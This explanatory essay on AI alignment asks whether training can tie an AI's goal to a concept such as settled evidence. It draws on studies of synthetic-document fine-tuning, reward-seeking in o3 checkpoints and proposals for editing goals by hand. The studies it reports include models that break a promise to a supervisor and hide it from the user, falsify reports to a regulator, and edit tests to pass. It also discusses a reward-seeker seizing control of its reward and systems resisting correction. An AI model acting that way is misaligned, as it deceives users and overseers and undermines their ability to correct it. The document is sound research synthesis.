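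Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several simpler explanations for the improvement. When they kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, so the gains depended on the reward, not just the subject matter. The model trained on good traits also refused more often than the ordinary model on the alignment evaluations (23.9% versus 13.2%). But in cases where both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

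They point out that the evaluations may be more familiar than they look. Describing medical evidence honestly and not faking a programming test result are very different tasks, but both may depend on one underlying tendency toward honesty. This would explain the improvement, but the tendency could be a goal that refers to the model's concept of honesty or a strong habit that applies in many situations.

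The new behavior was also fairly hard to remove. After the researchers trained the model to give bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. Since the comparison model had missed the ordinary reinforcement learning too, the special data may not explain the whole difference. This kind of persistence could help protect a limited goal from corruption, but a goal that resisted every change would also preserve an early, mistaken idea of enough. The model's behavior could still change, since it remained about as responsive as the ordinary model to prompts that asked for more careful medical answers.

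### What a few contrary examples can undo

The cheese experiment depended on demonstrations that fit both values perfectly. Real training data rarely does, and Baines and colleagues tested what happens when a small part of it favors the wrong value. They invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by factors such as how little work they have had that year and never mentions cost. Another set described dispatchers who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

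Both models then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the price favored the same crew. In new cases where the two disagreed, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, which so far repeats the cheese result in a cleaner setting.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens of documents about it. The profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the altered charter model's answers showed roughly as much knowledge of the charter and support for it as before.

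Choosing the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 demonstrations, while following the charter fits only 8,028, which could lead gradient descent to favor the cheapest crew. The 2% of demonstrations that don't follow the charter were enough to spoil the model's goal, just as placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels was enough to improve an agent's goal considerably. If the research assistant's reviewer wrongly approved of early stopping in 2% of cases, always for the same reason, documents about settled evidence might offer little protection.

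Baines and colleagues repeated the agentic misalignment experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with 2% of the demonstrations reversed. Harmful behavior rose from 6% to 31% in the model that had been trained on the documents, but reached 65% in the model that hadn't.

The documents also had less effect when reinforcement learning replaced the demonstrations. In a Gemma model that answered without reasoning first, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when it came before demonstrations, but by only 8 when it came before reinforcement learning on similar ambiguous cases. A version that reasoned before answering often discussed the charter's rules, sometimes word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

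Another experiment tests more directly what the goal refers to. The charter has seven clauses that can decide a case. The documents covered all seven, but the demonstrations, which now always favored the charter, covered only five. If the model's goal were "do what the charter says", it should also have followed the other two clauses, provided it remembered them. The documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains were even smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing dispatchers applying them.

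So the models generalized from five rules to seven, but not very well. That looks more like a partial connection to the charter, or a set of rules learned at different strengths, than a clean pointer to it.

### A pointer or a wider set of associations

A trained value can spread to new subjects whether or not the model's goal points at a concept. A goal that refers to affordability should apply to trains and paintings as well as cheese, because the concept does. A snapshot of the concept would apply to them equally well. So would a large set of separate associations, such as liking cheap tickets and liking prints more than original paintings, if the documents had mentioned enough subjects.

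These possibilities differ in what happens when the model later acquires a different idea of what is affordable.

| What training left in the model | A new subject, with the same concept | A familiar subject, after the concept changes |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that consults the current concept | Prefers the affordable option | The preference changes too |
| A goal that uses a copy of the concept | Prefers the affordable option | The preference stays the same |
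| Many separate associations | Prefers the affordable option if the subject is similar enough to earlier ones | Most preferences stay the same |

The experiments on spread all belong in the middle column, where the three possibilities are hard to tell apart.

Liu and colleagues found that values with similar internal activity tend to affect each other in training, which gives some support to the idea of associations. Training one value thus also affects nearby values to varying degrees. But a goal that pointed at a slightly blurred concept might have the same effect, so the result doesn't rule out pointers.

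The same kind of similarity helped predict how firmly a model would hold its values. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a response that violated a value, as though the model had given it, and checked whether the model returned to its values or kept violating them. Sets whose values the model represented more similarly were more robust, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.12, which was not statistically significant. A developer who wants an assistant to keep to its idea of enough under pressure might therefore benefit from checking which other values the model represents similarly. But a model could return to a value after a bad answer even if that value didn't follow a changing concept.

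None of these studies changed the concept after training the goal and then checked whether behavior followed. In the cheese experiment, the documents came first, and the models' ideas of affordability were not changed afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, but it rewarded harmless behavior directly. The bad medical advice and the 164 contrary demonstrations also showed the model different things to do. These experiments are therefore evidence that developers can influence what a goal refers to when it forms, but the optimistic argument also needs the goal to keep following the concept after that.

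The cheese models would be convenient for testing this. Suppose that after the demonstrations, a researcher gave the affordability model new documents arguing that affordability depends on cost over several years, including repairs and supplies, rather than on purchase price. The documents would not mention what the model should prefer. If the model already knew the price of ink, and now began to prefer a more expensive printer with cheap cartridges, its goal would seem to be using the new concept. The researcher would also have to give the same documents to a model without the cheese training, in case reading them was enough to produce the preference. Researchers have already changed models' beliefs after training to see whether their behavior changes too, but those beliefs were about what a grader rewards.

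## When reinforcement learning points the goal at the grader

The reviewer's approval is an especially likely wrong target for a research assistant's goal, because approval earns the reward. In reinforcement learning, the grader is the program, second model or person that scores a model's outputs. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else.

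A model can earn high reward without being reward-seeking. An assistant that reads until the evidence is settled might satisfy its reviewer every time without considering what the reviewer wants. Reward-seeking can also depend on the situation. For example, a model might try to please the user in conversation but think about graders when it writes code.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a case in which a user asked a model for an odd number, but the prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model openly decided to disregard the user and satisfy the grader.

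They chose that transcript because it was striking, but written reasoning like this is a poor basis for measurement. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing the belief down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it does. So they changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behavior changed too.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning on two copies of the same model. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users who preferred ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader more than the users.

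The documents described only what each party preferred. Unlike the documents developers use to instill values, they never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, because a model might simply have imitated that system.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would be much easier, but a model might not believe them or might recognize the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. A prompt-based test would have counted this as loyalty to users.

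Early versions of the test failed because they described only one party's preferences. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European Union regulation that required comprehensions. The model wrote comprehensions, but its reasoning showed it did so because it thought the leadership would want to comply. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It could also make a well-behaved model look reward-seeking, because a model that cares about users might reasonably guess that users like whatever the grader rewards. Giving the two parties opposite preferences rules out belief transfer as an explanation.

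With G for the grader, D for the other party, f for comprehensions and ¬f for loops, let R(G_f, D_¬f) be how often a copy writes comprehensions when it believes the grader wants them and the other party doesn't. The gap between the copies is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

A positive gap means that the model sides more with the grader. But if a model already writes comprehensions 98% of the time, its rate can rise by only two percentage points, however much it cares about the grader. The researchers therefore mostly report the gap in log-odds,

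Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99.5% is about as large as one from 50% to 80%, since both multiply the odds by roughly four. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would give infinite values, so the researchers add one imaginary result of each kind before calculating.

### Models with a known target

To check that the test measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues built three models whose targets they knew. They put gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, in workspaces where pleasing users, a grader and OpenAI's leadership required incompatible actions. For each model, they chose one of these parties and kept the runs in which the final action pleased it. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs to make pleasing that party the model's own aim, and trained a new version on the edited runs.

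On short Python problems, the test identified the right target for all three versions. For example, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when it believed the grader wanted them and users didn't than when it believed the opposite.

The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that version rather than the test, because the original model already favored the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. They may be right, and the version had moved toward users compared with the original. But it's a pity that this was the weakest case, because developers most need to recognize a model that really serves its users.

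These models also bear on whether developers can choose what a goal points at. Their training examples included none of the coding styles in the test. When documents later changed what the leadership-pleasing version believed about the leadership's taste in code, its code changed to match. So fairly ordinary fine-tuning produced something that behaved like a pointer to a chosen target. However, the reasoning in the examples stated the target openly, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that so little training produced surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

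### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used.

The researchers tested three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping immediately. They set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented European law. With two copies of each combination, this required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

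Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from early to late in training, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. The gap clearly grew on the short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but the results were mixed on two other sets of tasks that the researchers examined closely.

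The promise task also allowed a more important test than the one involving quotation marks. The model needs a restricted file-editing tool to finish the job, but it can get permission to use the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint was trained on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy was trained on documents in which these preferences were reversed.

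| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing tasks changed little. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty did make it keep its word, even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished. A natural explanation is that the late checkpoint had already assumed that the grader rewarded finishing.

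In one transcript that fits this explanation well, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but predicted that the grader would only run tests on the code. It made the promise and broke it without telling the user. The same contrast between the checkpoints appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

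Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks where cheating was rewarded. Both had learned to edit the tests that checked their code. A model could in principle learn this kind of reward hacking as a narrow habit, without any beliefs about graders. But the average gap in the grader's favor on comprehensions was 86 percentage points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points after training, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain a new preference for comprehensions.

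### How far to trust the trend

The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably. On an unfamiliar model, a gap near zero could therefore mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the set-up has failed. Models that could answer direct questions about the documents didn't always recall them during a task, particularly a complex one.

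The fine-tuning may also have changed the models in unintended ways. A more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide how it would otherwise have acted.

Chance differences between fine-tuning runs seem to be a smaller problem. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier recipe, the final rates were within four percentage points of each other. This range probably understates the variation, since any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

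*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This may be one of the ambiguous failures that Højmark and colleagues warn about, or Olmo's training may not have made it reward-seeking. The o3 result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can have this effect, but someone would need to run the test on more models to learn how often it does.

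### A pointer with the wrong target

The late o3 checkpoint changed its behavior without being shown new examples of keeping or breaking promises, or being rewarded for either. The only intended change was to its beliefs about what various parties wanted. We would expect this result if its goal pointed at the concept "what the grader would reward". If it had instead been following a snapshot of that concept from earlier in training, or a fixed habit of finishing tasks, the two copies would have behaved alike.

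That is encouraging for the third premise of the optimistic argument about "enough", which needs a goal that depends on the system's current understanding. Reinforcement learning seems able to produce such goals without anyone designing them. But this model's goal points at the wrong target. The model belongs in the top right cell of the earlier table of pointing and fixed goals, where learning more makes a system better at getting accepted.

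Two other findings fit this reading. According to Højmark and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic documents to instill beliefs in language models about which outputs reward models score highly, and the language models then behaved accordingly. A reward model is a network trained to score another model's outputs. Højmark and colleagues also report that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, the model's behavior shifted and it earned less reward in training. Suppressing the representation intervenes on the concept more directly, because it doesn't depend on the model believing any documents.

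Association might be a simpler explanation for some of the o3 results. Documents that repeatedly mention graders and comprehensions together could link the two, so a coding task that resembles a graded exercise could make the model more likely to use comprehensions. Swapping the preferences doesn't rule this out, since it swaps the associations too. But association explains the promise task less well, because the model's reasoning there weighed what the grader would do against what the leadership wanted.

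A reward-seeking research assistant might still have a kind of limited goal. If it learned that reviewers now accept three sources, it would read three and stop. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, and that many systems of this broad kind would be satisfied with modest resources. It describes them as easier to defend against than systems that scheme for long-term goals, but predicts that wildly superhuman ones would pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

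Whether such an assistant stays modest depends partly on how it treats uncertainty. If its goal is to stop once the reviewer will probably accept the answer, it has a stopping point. If its goal is to make as sure as possible that the reviewer accepts the answer, it could always keep going by learning more about the reviewer or gaining more influence over the review. In the extreme case, a reward-seeker might try to take control of the reward process.

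An assistant that stops when the evidence is settled can still do so when no one reviews its work, but one whose idea of enough is whatever its grader would accept has no defined stopping point without a grader. It might imagine a grader and try to satisfy that, or fall back on some other habit from training, and developers would have little basis for predicting which.

### Why more variety might favor the grader

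*Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This is a reason for caution about varied training as a remedy for crude correlates, even with a method such as minimax regret that seeks out the cases where a correlate fails. Arguments of this kind have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for testing them by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

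Like natural selection, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to appear in the outputs that score well, including traits that did nothing to earn the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very simple simulated learner. Its reward depended only on the quality of its actions, but an unrewarded trait still spread when it was more common among good actions, and declined when it was more common among bad ones.

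How fast a behavior spreads depends on how common it is to begin with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the formula

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

to predict how reinforcement learning will change a model's behavior. Here Δθ is the change from one batch of training, π is how common the behavior is, Ā is its average advantage in reward, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. A behavior that appears in 1% of outputs with an advantage of 0.5 gets the same push as one that appears in half of them with an advantage of 0.01. A behavior that never appears gets no push at all, however well it would have scored.

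Suppose developers have a fixed budget of 100,000 practice runs. If they divide these evenly among ten kinds of task, training has 10,000 chances to strengthen a habit that works for only one kind. With a thousand kinds, it has 100. The strategy "work out what the grader rewards and do that" is useful in all 100,000 runs either way, so greater variety weakens narrow habits without weakening this general strategy. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out rare, as long as training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diversity this takes.

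Reward-seeking seems to appear often enough for training to strengthen it. Højmark and colleagues note that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated, without being prompted, about what a hypothetical grader would check. This is a problem for Wheaton's argument, which assumes that a pretrained model doesn't know it is in training when its goals form.

But "work out what the user needs and do that" is also useful in every kind of task, and "stop when the evidence settles the question" is useful in every task that involves evidence. Varied training tasks count heavily against "stop at ten sources", as supporters of variety hoped. They don't favor either working out what the user needs or working out what the grader rewards, as long as the grader always rewards what users need.

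Real graders make mistakes, and in the cases they get wrong, training favors an assistant that predicts the grader over one with the intended goal. If the reviewer is wrong in 1% of cases, and the assistant with the intended goal scores 0 on those and 1 on the rest, it averages 0.99, while one that predicts the reviewer perfectly averages 1. The small but steady pressure that was supposed to eliminate the ten-source goal now pushes the assistant away from the goal the developers wanted. Adding more kinds of task doesn't help if the same reviewer scores them all.

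In practice the pressure may be weaker, because predicting a reviewer takes effort and the predictions will sometimes be wrong. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training can favor, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. It mentions inoculation prompting as one way to help the intended goal compete. Developers tell the model during training that it may exploit a known flaw in the scoring. A model that follows instructions then earns the reward too, so the reward-seeker has less of an advantage and training is less likely to replace the intended goal.

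OpenAI improved models broadly by rewarding good traits, which may be evidence that varied training can favor the intended goals. But a capable reward-seeker would also do well on evaluations of good behavior if it thought that graders wanted good behavior. Distinguishing a model with the intended goals from a reward-seeker requires a test that changes what the model believes about the grader.

### The same test for a limit

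No published study seems to have applied this kind of test to a model's idea of enough, so the following design is a new proposal. It takes a research assistant that has already learned when to stop and tests whether its stopping point depends on its beliefs about the evidence or about the grader.

The tasks ask when certain events took place in an invented region, and the evidence comes from invented local registers, so that the assistant has no earlier opinion of them. One copy of the assistant trains on documents about careful clerks who checked every entry with witnesses. These documents imply that each independent entry multiplies the odds of a date being right by 32. The other copy trains on documents about careless clerks, which imply that each independent entry multiplies the odds by only 3.2. Starting from even odds, the first copy needs two entries to reach the 0.999 threshold used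 earlier, and the second needs six. None of the documents mentions when a researcher should stop.

Each copy also reads about the grader, whose standard is always the opposite. The grader accepts only answers that cite six entries when two settle the date, and accepts answers that cite two when six are necessary.

Belief transfer could confound the result, because an assistant might infer from a demanding grader that the registers are unreliable. The documents should therefore attribute the grader's rule to something irrelevant, such as the number of blank lines on an old form.

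The table shows how many entries the assistant would read under each kind of goal, assuming that a snapshot of the assistant's old concept would require four entries from an unfamiliar register and that the budget allows fifty.

| What the goal uses | Two entries settle the date, grader wants six | Six entries settle the date, grader wants two |
|---|---|---|
| Current concept of settled evidence | 2 | 6 |
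| Current beliefs about the grader | 6 | 2 |
| Snapshot of the old concept | 4 | 4 |
| Ten sources | 10 | 10 |
| The whole budget | 50 | 50 |

The copies behave alike whether the goal uses a snapshot of the concept or a fixed count. Adding entries that obviously duplicate one another would distinguish these two cases, as long as the old concept already took duplicates into account.

Many assistants will probably have mixed goals, and comparing two copies can't show the mixture. Let e be how much the belief about evidence shifts the log-odds of stopping by the third entry, and let g be the same for the belief about the grader. If the two effects add, the comparison above measures e − g. A small difference could mean the assistant ignores both beliefs or follows both equally. The *o3* experiments have the same ambiguity because their gap also compares the grader's influence with another party's.

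Two more copies would solve this, one in which the evidence and the grader's standard both call for two entries and one in which both call for six. The difference between them measures e + g. Suppose the copies with conflicting standards stop by the third entry 80% and 20% of the time, and the copies with matching standards do so 90% and 10% of the time. Then e − g is about 2.8 and e + g is about 4.4, so e is about 3.6 and g is about 0.8. This assistant would be following mainly the evidence and, to a lesser extent, the grader.

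The test would need the same kind of validation as the original. Researchers could train one assistant to stop when the evidence is settled, another to stop when the grader would accept the answer, and a third to stop based on the number of sources. They could then check that the test identifies each correctly. They should also give the documents to a version of the assistant from before it learned when to stop, in case reading about careful clerks is enough to make any model stop early. Running the test at several checkpoints would show whether e or g grows as reinforcement learning continues.

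The most misleading result would come from an assistant that had forgotten the grader's rule. A reward-seeker would then have to guess what the grader rewards, and "enough good evidence" is a sensible guess. It would stop after two entries from the careful clerks and six from the careless ones, just like an assistant with the intended goal. After each stop, researchers would therefore need to ask the assistant, in a separate copy of the conversation, how likely the date is to be right and how many entries the grader requires. If the assistant can't answer the second question, its good behavior isn't evidence of a good goal. Even a correct answer isn't conclusive, because the question may have reminded the assistant of a rule it hadn't considered during the task.

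## Attaching the goal to a concept by hand and limiting later changes

Developers shape a system's goal indirectly through rewards, documents and demonstrations, but gradient descent determines what the goal refers to. Some alignment researchers have proposed choosing this by hand. Developers would let the system learn about the world, look inside it for the concept they want, and make that concept its goal. A research assistant would then not have to infer from practice questions whether to aim for settled evidence, ten sources or a satisfied reviewer.

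### Byrnes's plan and the moon

In 2023, Steven Byrnes proposed a plan of this kind for "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical system that learns roughly as a human brain does over a lifetime. The system would have a world model, which produces thoughts and plans, and a separate value function, which rates how good or bad each thought is.

Byrnes explains the idea with the moon. Suppose the person you admire most tells you that the moon is wonderful, and you are completely convinced. You would probably spend more time looking at it, you might collect moon-themed cards or volunteer for a lunar mission, and you would strongly object to anyone blowing it up. Your beliefs about the moon could be the same as before, but you now attach a different value to that one concept.

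This affects so much behavior because thoughts have parts. As a simple model, Byrnes treats the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

If the thought of a moon poster is 40% about the moon and 60% about things you don't care about, raising the value of "moon" from 0 to 10 raises the value of the poster from 0 to 4, even if nobody has taught you to like posters.

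For an AI system, the plan uses "human flourishing" in place of the moon:

1. Train the system until it has learned the concept, which it needs in order to understand people who use those words. This has to happen before it is willing and able to undermine its developers.
2. Find the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the concept, for example by recording which neurons respond when someone in a video says the words.
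3. Check the candidate by studying when those neurons are active and what they connect to.
4. Edit the value function so that this pattern has a very high value, perhaps with everything else at zero.
5. Limit later changes to the system's desires, so that this one can't fade and no other can become as strong.

The last step comes from *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), in which Byrnes revisits the plan and is more pessimistic about it than before.

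If everything else were set to zero value, a perfect planner would still recharge its battery, because it could see that this eventually helps people flourish. A real system can't work everything out from first principles each time, so Byrnes would let useful habits acquire some value of their own, though less than the main goal. The system might later decide that it cares more about those habits, and Byrnes doesn't rule this out.

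Byrnes is less worried that the system would cheat by convincing itself that everyone is flourishing. Someone who loves the moon would reject a plan that tricked them into thinking a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon, because they would judge the plan by what they care about now. Similarly, an assistant that valued settled evidence would have no reason to convince itself that weak evidence was strong.

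The moon example also fits a limited goal less well because people who love something usually want more of it. An assistant that loved settled evidence might look for new questions to settle, or keep making old answers more certain. So besides choosing the right concept, developers would have to make it a condition for stopping, for example by making further reading on a question lose its value once the assistant judges the question settled.

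### Giving a search a new target

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes a similar edit for systems that have no separate value function. Developers would find the system's concept of what they want and the internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal, then rewire that process to make that concept its goal. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

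The method assumes that the system has a recognizable concept of the right target and a general search process that can accept different targets. If both assumptions hold, developers can set the goal directly, so they don't have to worry that training will produce a different goal from the one they specified. They still have to specify a good one. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

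In the comments, several people doubted that trained systems would contain such a search. One pointed out that a strong chess program combines search with heuristics that are good only for winning. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, its search would still run, but its heuristics for choosing which moves to examine would be mostly useless. Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics for new goals. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which helps in finding a path between any two points. Wentworth also noted that people take on new goals at work all the time, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice.

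Both views are plausible, and the right one may depend on the task. A research assistant may well search for the best way to answer a question but stop out of habit, just as Claude continued a Spanish passage without using the concept of Spanish that researchers had edited. Changing the target of its search would then change which sources it looked for but not when it stopped.

Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, grouped these proposals in 2024 under the name "goals selected from learned knowledge". Herd compares ordinary training to teaching an alien about kindness by showing it examples, from which the alien might conclude that you meant something slightly different, such as charity. If you could read its mind a little, you could instead wait until it was thinking of kindness and tell it "that!"

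Herd adds a third version, in which developers write the goal in words for an agent built around a language model. This is by far the easiest version to try, but it relies on the model acting on what the words mean, and the *BioBlue* runs show that models don't always keep to a limit given in a prompt.

| Proposal | What the system has to contain | What developers change |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's plan | A world model and a separate value function | The value of one concept |
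| Wentworth's plan | A general search process that accepts different targets | The target of the search |
| Herd's language-model version | A language model that plans toward goals stated in words | The wording of the goal |

All three also depend on timing, because developers have to intervene after the system has learned a good concept and before it can resist. Herd thinks this is feasible because large networks learn at a fairly predictable rate.

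### Is it the right concept?

When you tell the alien "that!", it might be thinking of the word "kindness", or of a particular person who is kind. Byrnes raises the same problem for the second step of the plan. The neurons that respond when someone in a video says "human flourishing" might represent flourishing, a person saying those words, or a person saying them in a video. Similarly, the pattern that the research assistant's developers take for "enough" might represent "someone says it is enough".

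Suppose developers look for the pattern for "enough" using two kinds of text. In one, the evidence is settled and a character says so. In the other, the evidence is weak and nobody claims otherwise. The concepts "the evidence is enough" and "someone says it is enough" both sort these texts perfectly. The developers can tell the two concepts apart by adding texts in which the evidence is settled but nobody mentions it, and texts in which a character wrongly declares the matter closed. If the four kinds are equally common, a pattern for "someone says it is enough" now sorts only half of them correctly.

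This is a more manageable form of the same problem of distinguishing situations. Writing a few hundred texts is much easier than arranging correct rewards in unusual cases, and developers can discover a mistake before it becomes the system's goal. But they still have to think of the alternative to write texts that rule it out. There may also be no sharp concept to find. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that even if a system has concepts that correspond to what people care about, these could be very fuzzy.

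Some concepts are harder to locate than others. Byrnes chose "human flourishing" over "I am being helpful" partly because a system can encounter flourishing in videos, whereas developers can find the second concept only by catching the system being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell from its actions whether it is sincere or pretending. "The evidence settles this question" is more like flourishing, since courts, laboratories and newspapers provide many examples of it, so it would be easier to locate than "I have done enough."

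### Looking for "enough" inside a language model

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have already found something close to this concept. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2025), they gave language models portions of a text and tested whether the models' internal activity revealed if they had read enough to answer a question. For each attention head, the researchers trained a probe, a very simple classifier that computes

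p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

where x is the head's activity, w is a list of adjustable weights, and p is the estimated probability that the text so far is sufficient. Training changes only the probe, not the model. In LLaMA3.2-1B, a small model, some heads predicted sufficiency much better than others, and most of these were in the middle layers.

The probes show that the model has information about sufficiency, but not exactly which concept it has. According to *The Model Knows When to Stop* (2026), the probes' training labels were based on where the answer was located in the text, so the best heads might represent "the answer has appeared". In ordinary texts that is nearly the same as having enough evidence, but the answer can appear without enough evidence if the passage containing it is forged or a later passage contradicts it.

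The 2026 paper uses changes in the model's answer, rather than a trained probe, to decide when the model has read enough. After each chunk of text, the researchers check what answer it would give. This method has a weakness too, because seven copies of one report would probably also keep the answer stable. A third option is to ask the model whether it has read enough, but it might give whatever answer seems likely to please people. Since the three signals can fail in different ways, a candidate concept that agreed with all of them on difficult texts would be more convincing than one that agreed only with a probe.

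Even then, developers wouldn't know whether the model uses the concept to decide anything. They would have to change the pattern and see how the model's behavior changes, as Anthropic did when it swapped "France" for "China". Suppose they strengthened the candidate pattern while the evidence was still weak. If the assistant stopped early and also, when asked, called the question settled and bet heavily on its answer, the pattern would seem to represent the concept of settled evidence. If it stopped early but still called the evidence weak, the pattern probably just makes the assistant stop.

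So current methods can find candidates, compare them and test some of their effects, at least for fairly simple concepts, but they can't yet guarantee that a candidate will keep its meaning in untested situations.

A developer could also use a probe without changing the model's goal, by having software end the reading whenever p is high enough. *Knowing When to Stop* aims for the savings that come from stopping early. The software would enforce a limit even on an agent whose goal favored more searching, although such an agent might look for a way around it. Because the weights w would stay fixed, the probe would keep measuring the old pattern of activity if further training moved the model's concept to a different one.

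### Too much updating and too little

The fifth step of Byrnes's plan, limiting later changes to desires, is at least as difficult as finding the concept. Byrnes describes a brain-like system as having two learning processes, one that learns about the world and finds plans, and another that adjusts desires to match the reward. If someone tells you that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, your beliefs change but your desires don't. If you try a new activity and enjoy it, you acquire a desire to do it again.

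If the second process keeps running, the system's desires match the reward more and more closely, including its errors. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. If the reward includes human feedback, a sufficiently capable system could get more reward by threatening people. Even if the research assistant's goal of settled evidence were correctly installed by hand, over-sculpting would slowly turn it into a goal of satisfying the reviewer. The growth of reward-seeking during *o3*'s training is consistent with this.

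If developers stop the second process, they get under-sculpting, in which the system keeps whatever desires it had at that moment. These may depend on the order of its training tasks or on its random starting weights. Developers who stopped too early might preserve a habit of counting sources. Under-sculpting is less of a problem when they have just installed the goal themselves, and Byrnes considers it minor. The larger danger is that the desire refers to a fuzzy concept, which the system may extend to unfamiliar cases in ways nobody intended.

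Byrnes connects the two dangers to the familiar failures of goal misgeneralization, which happens when desires fail to update, and exploiting flaws in the reward, which happens when updates make desires worse.

### Holding desires while beliefs change

Developers can't avoid the dilemma by freezing everything. A research assistant that never learned anything new would be useless, and Byrnes thinks any system that does important work has to keep learning how the world works. Freezing the world model would also defeat the purpose of a concept-pointing goal, because if the assistant's judgment of enough stays at E_0, a goal that points at the current judgment behaves exactly like a snapshot.

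So the world model has to keep learning while the desire stays fixed. That is conceivable in the system Byrnes imagines, where beliefs and desires are separate. In a present-day language model, the same weights support both, so a training update meant to improve the model's beliefs may also change its goals. A model can learn new facts from its prompt without changing its weights, but it loses them when the conversation ends.

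The obvious way to keep a system's desires from changing is to stop updating them after a certain amount of training. Developers use a similar method, called early stopping, to keep a network from memorizing random errors in its data. It works when the network learns the real pattern before the errors. Byrnes expects a system to learn not to get caught before it learns honesty, so there may be no good moment to stop.

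Stopping all updates would probably also make the system less capable, because it could no longer form useful new habits. Byrnes therefore prefers selective limits. Developers could allow new desires but keep them too weak to override the installed one. The system might also protect its own desires, as Byrnes does when he avoids cigarettes so that he won't start wanting them. This helps if the system's desires are good, but it is a serious problem if they are bad, because the system would then resist correction. Byrnes expects this resistance by default from systems that care about the distant future. An assistant that only wants to settle today's question would seem to have less reason to resist.

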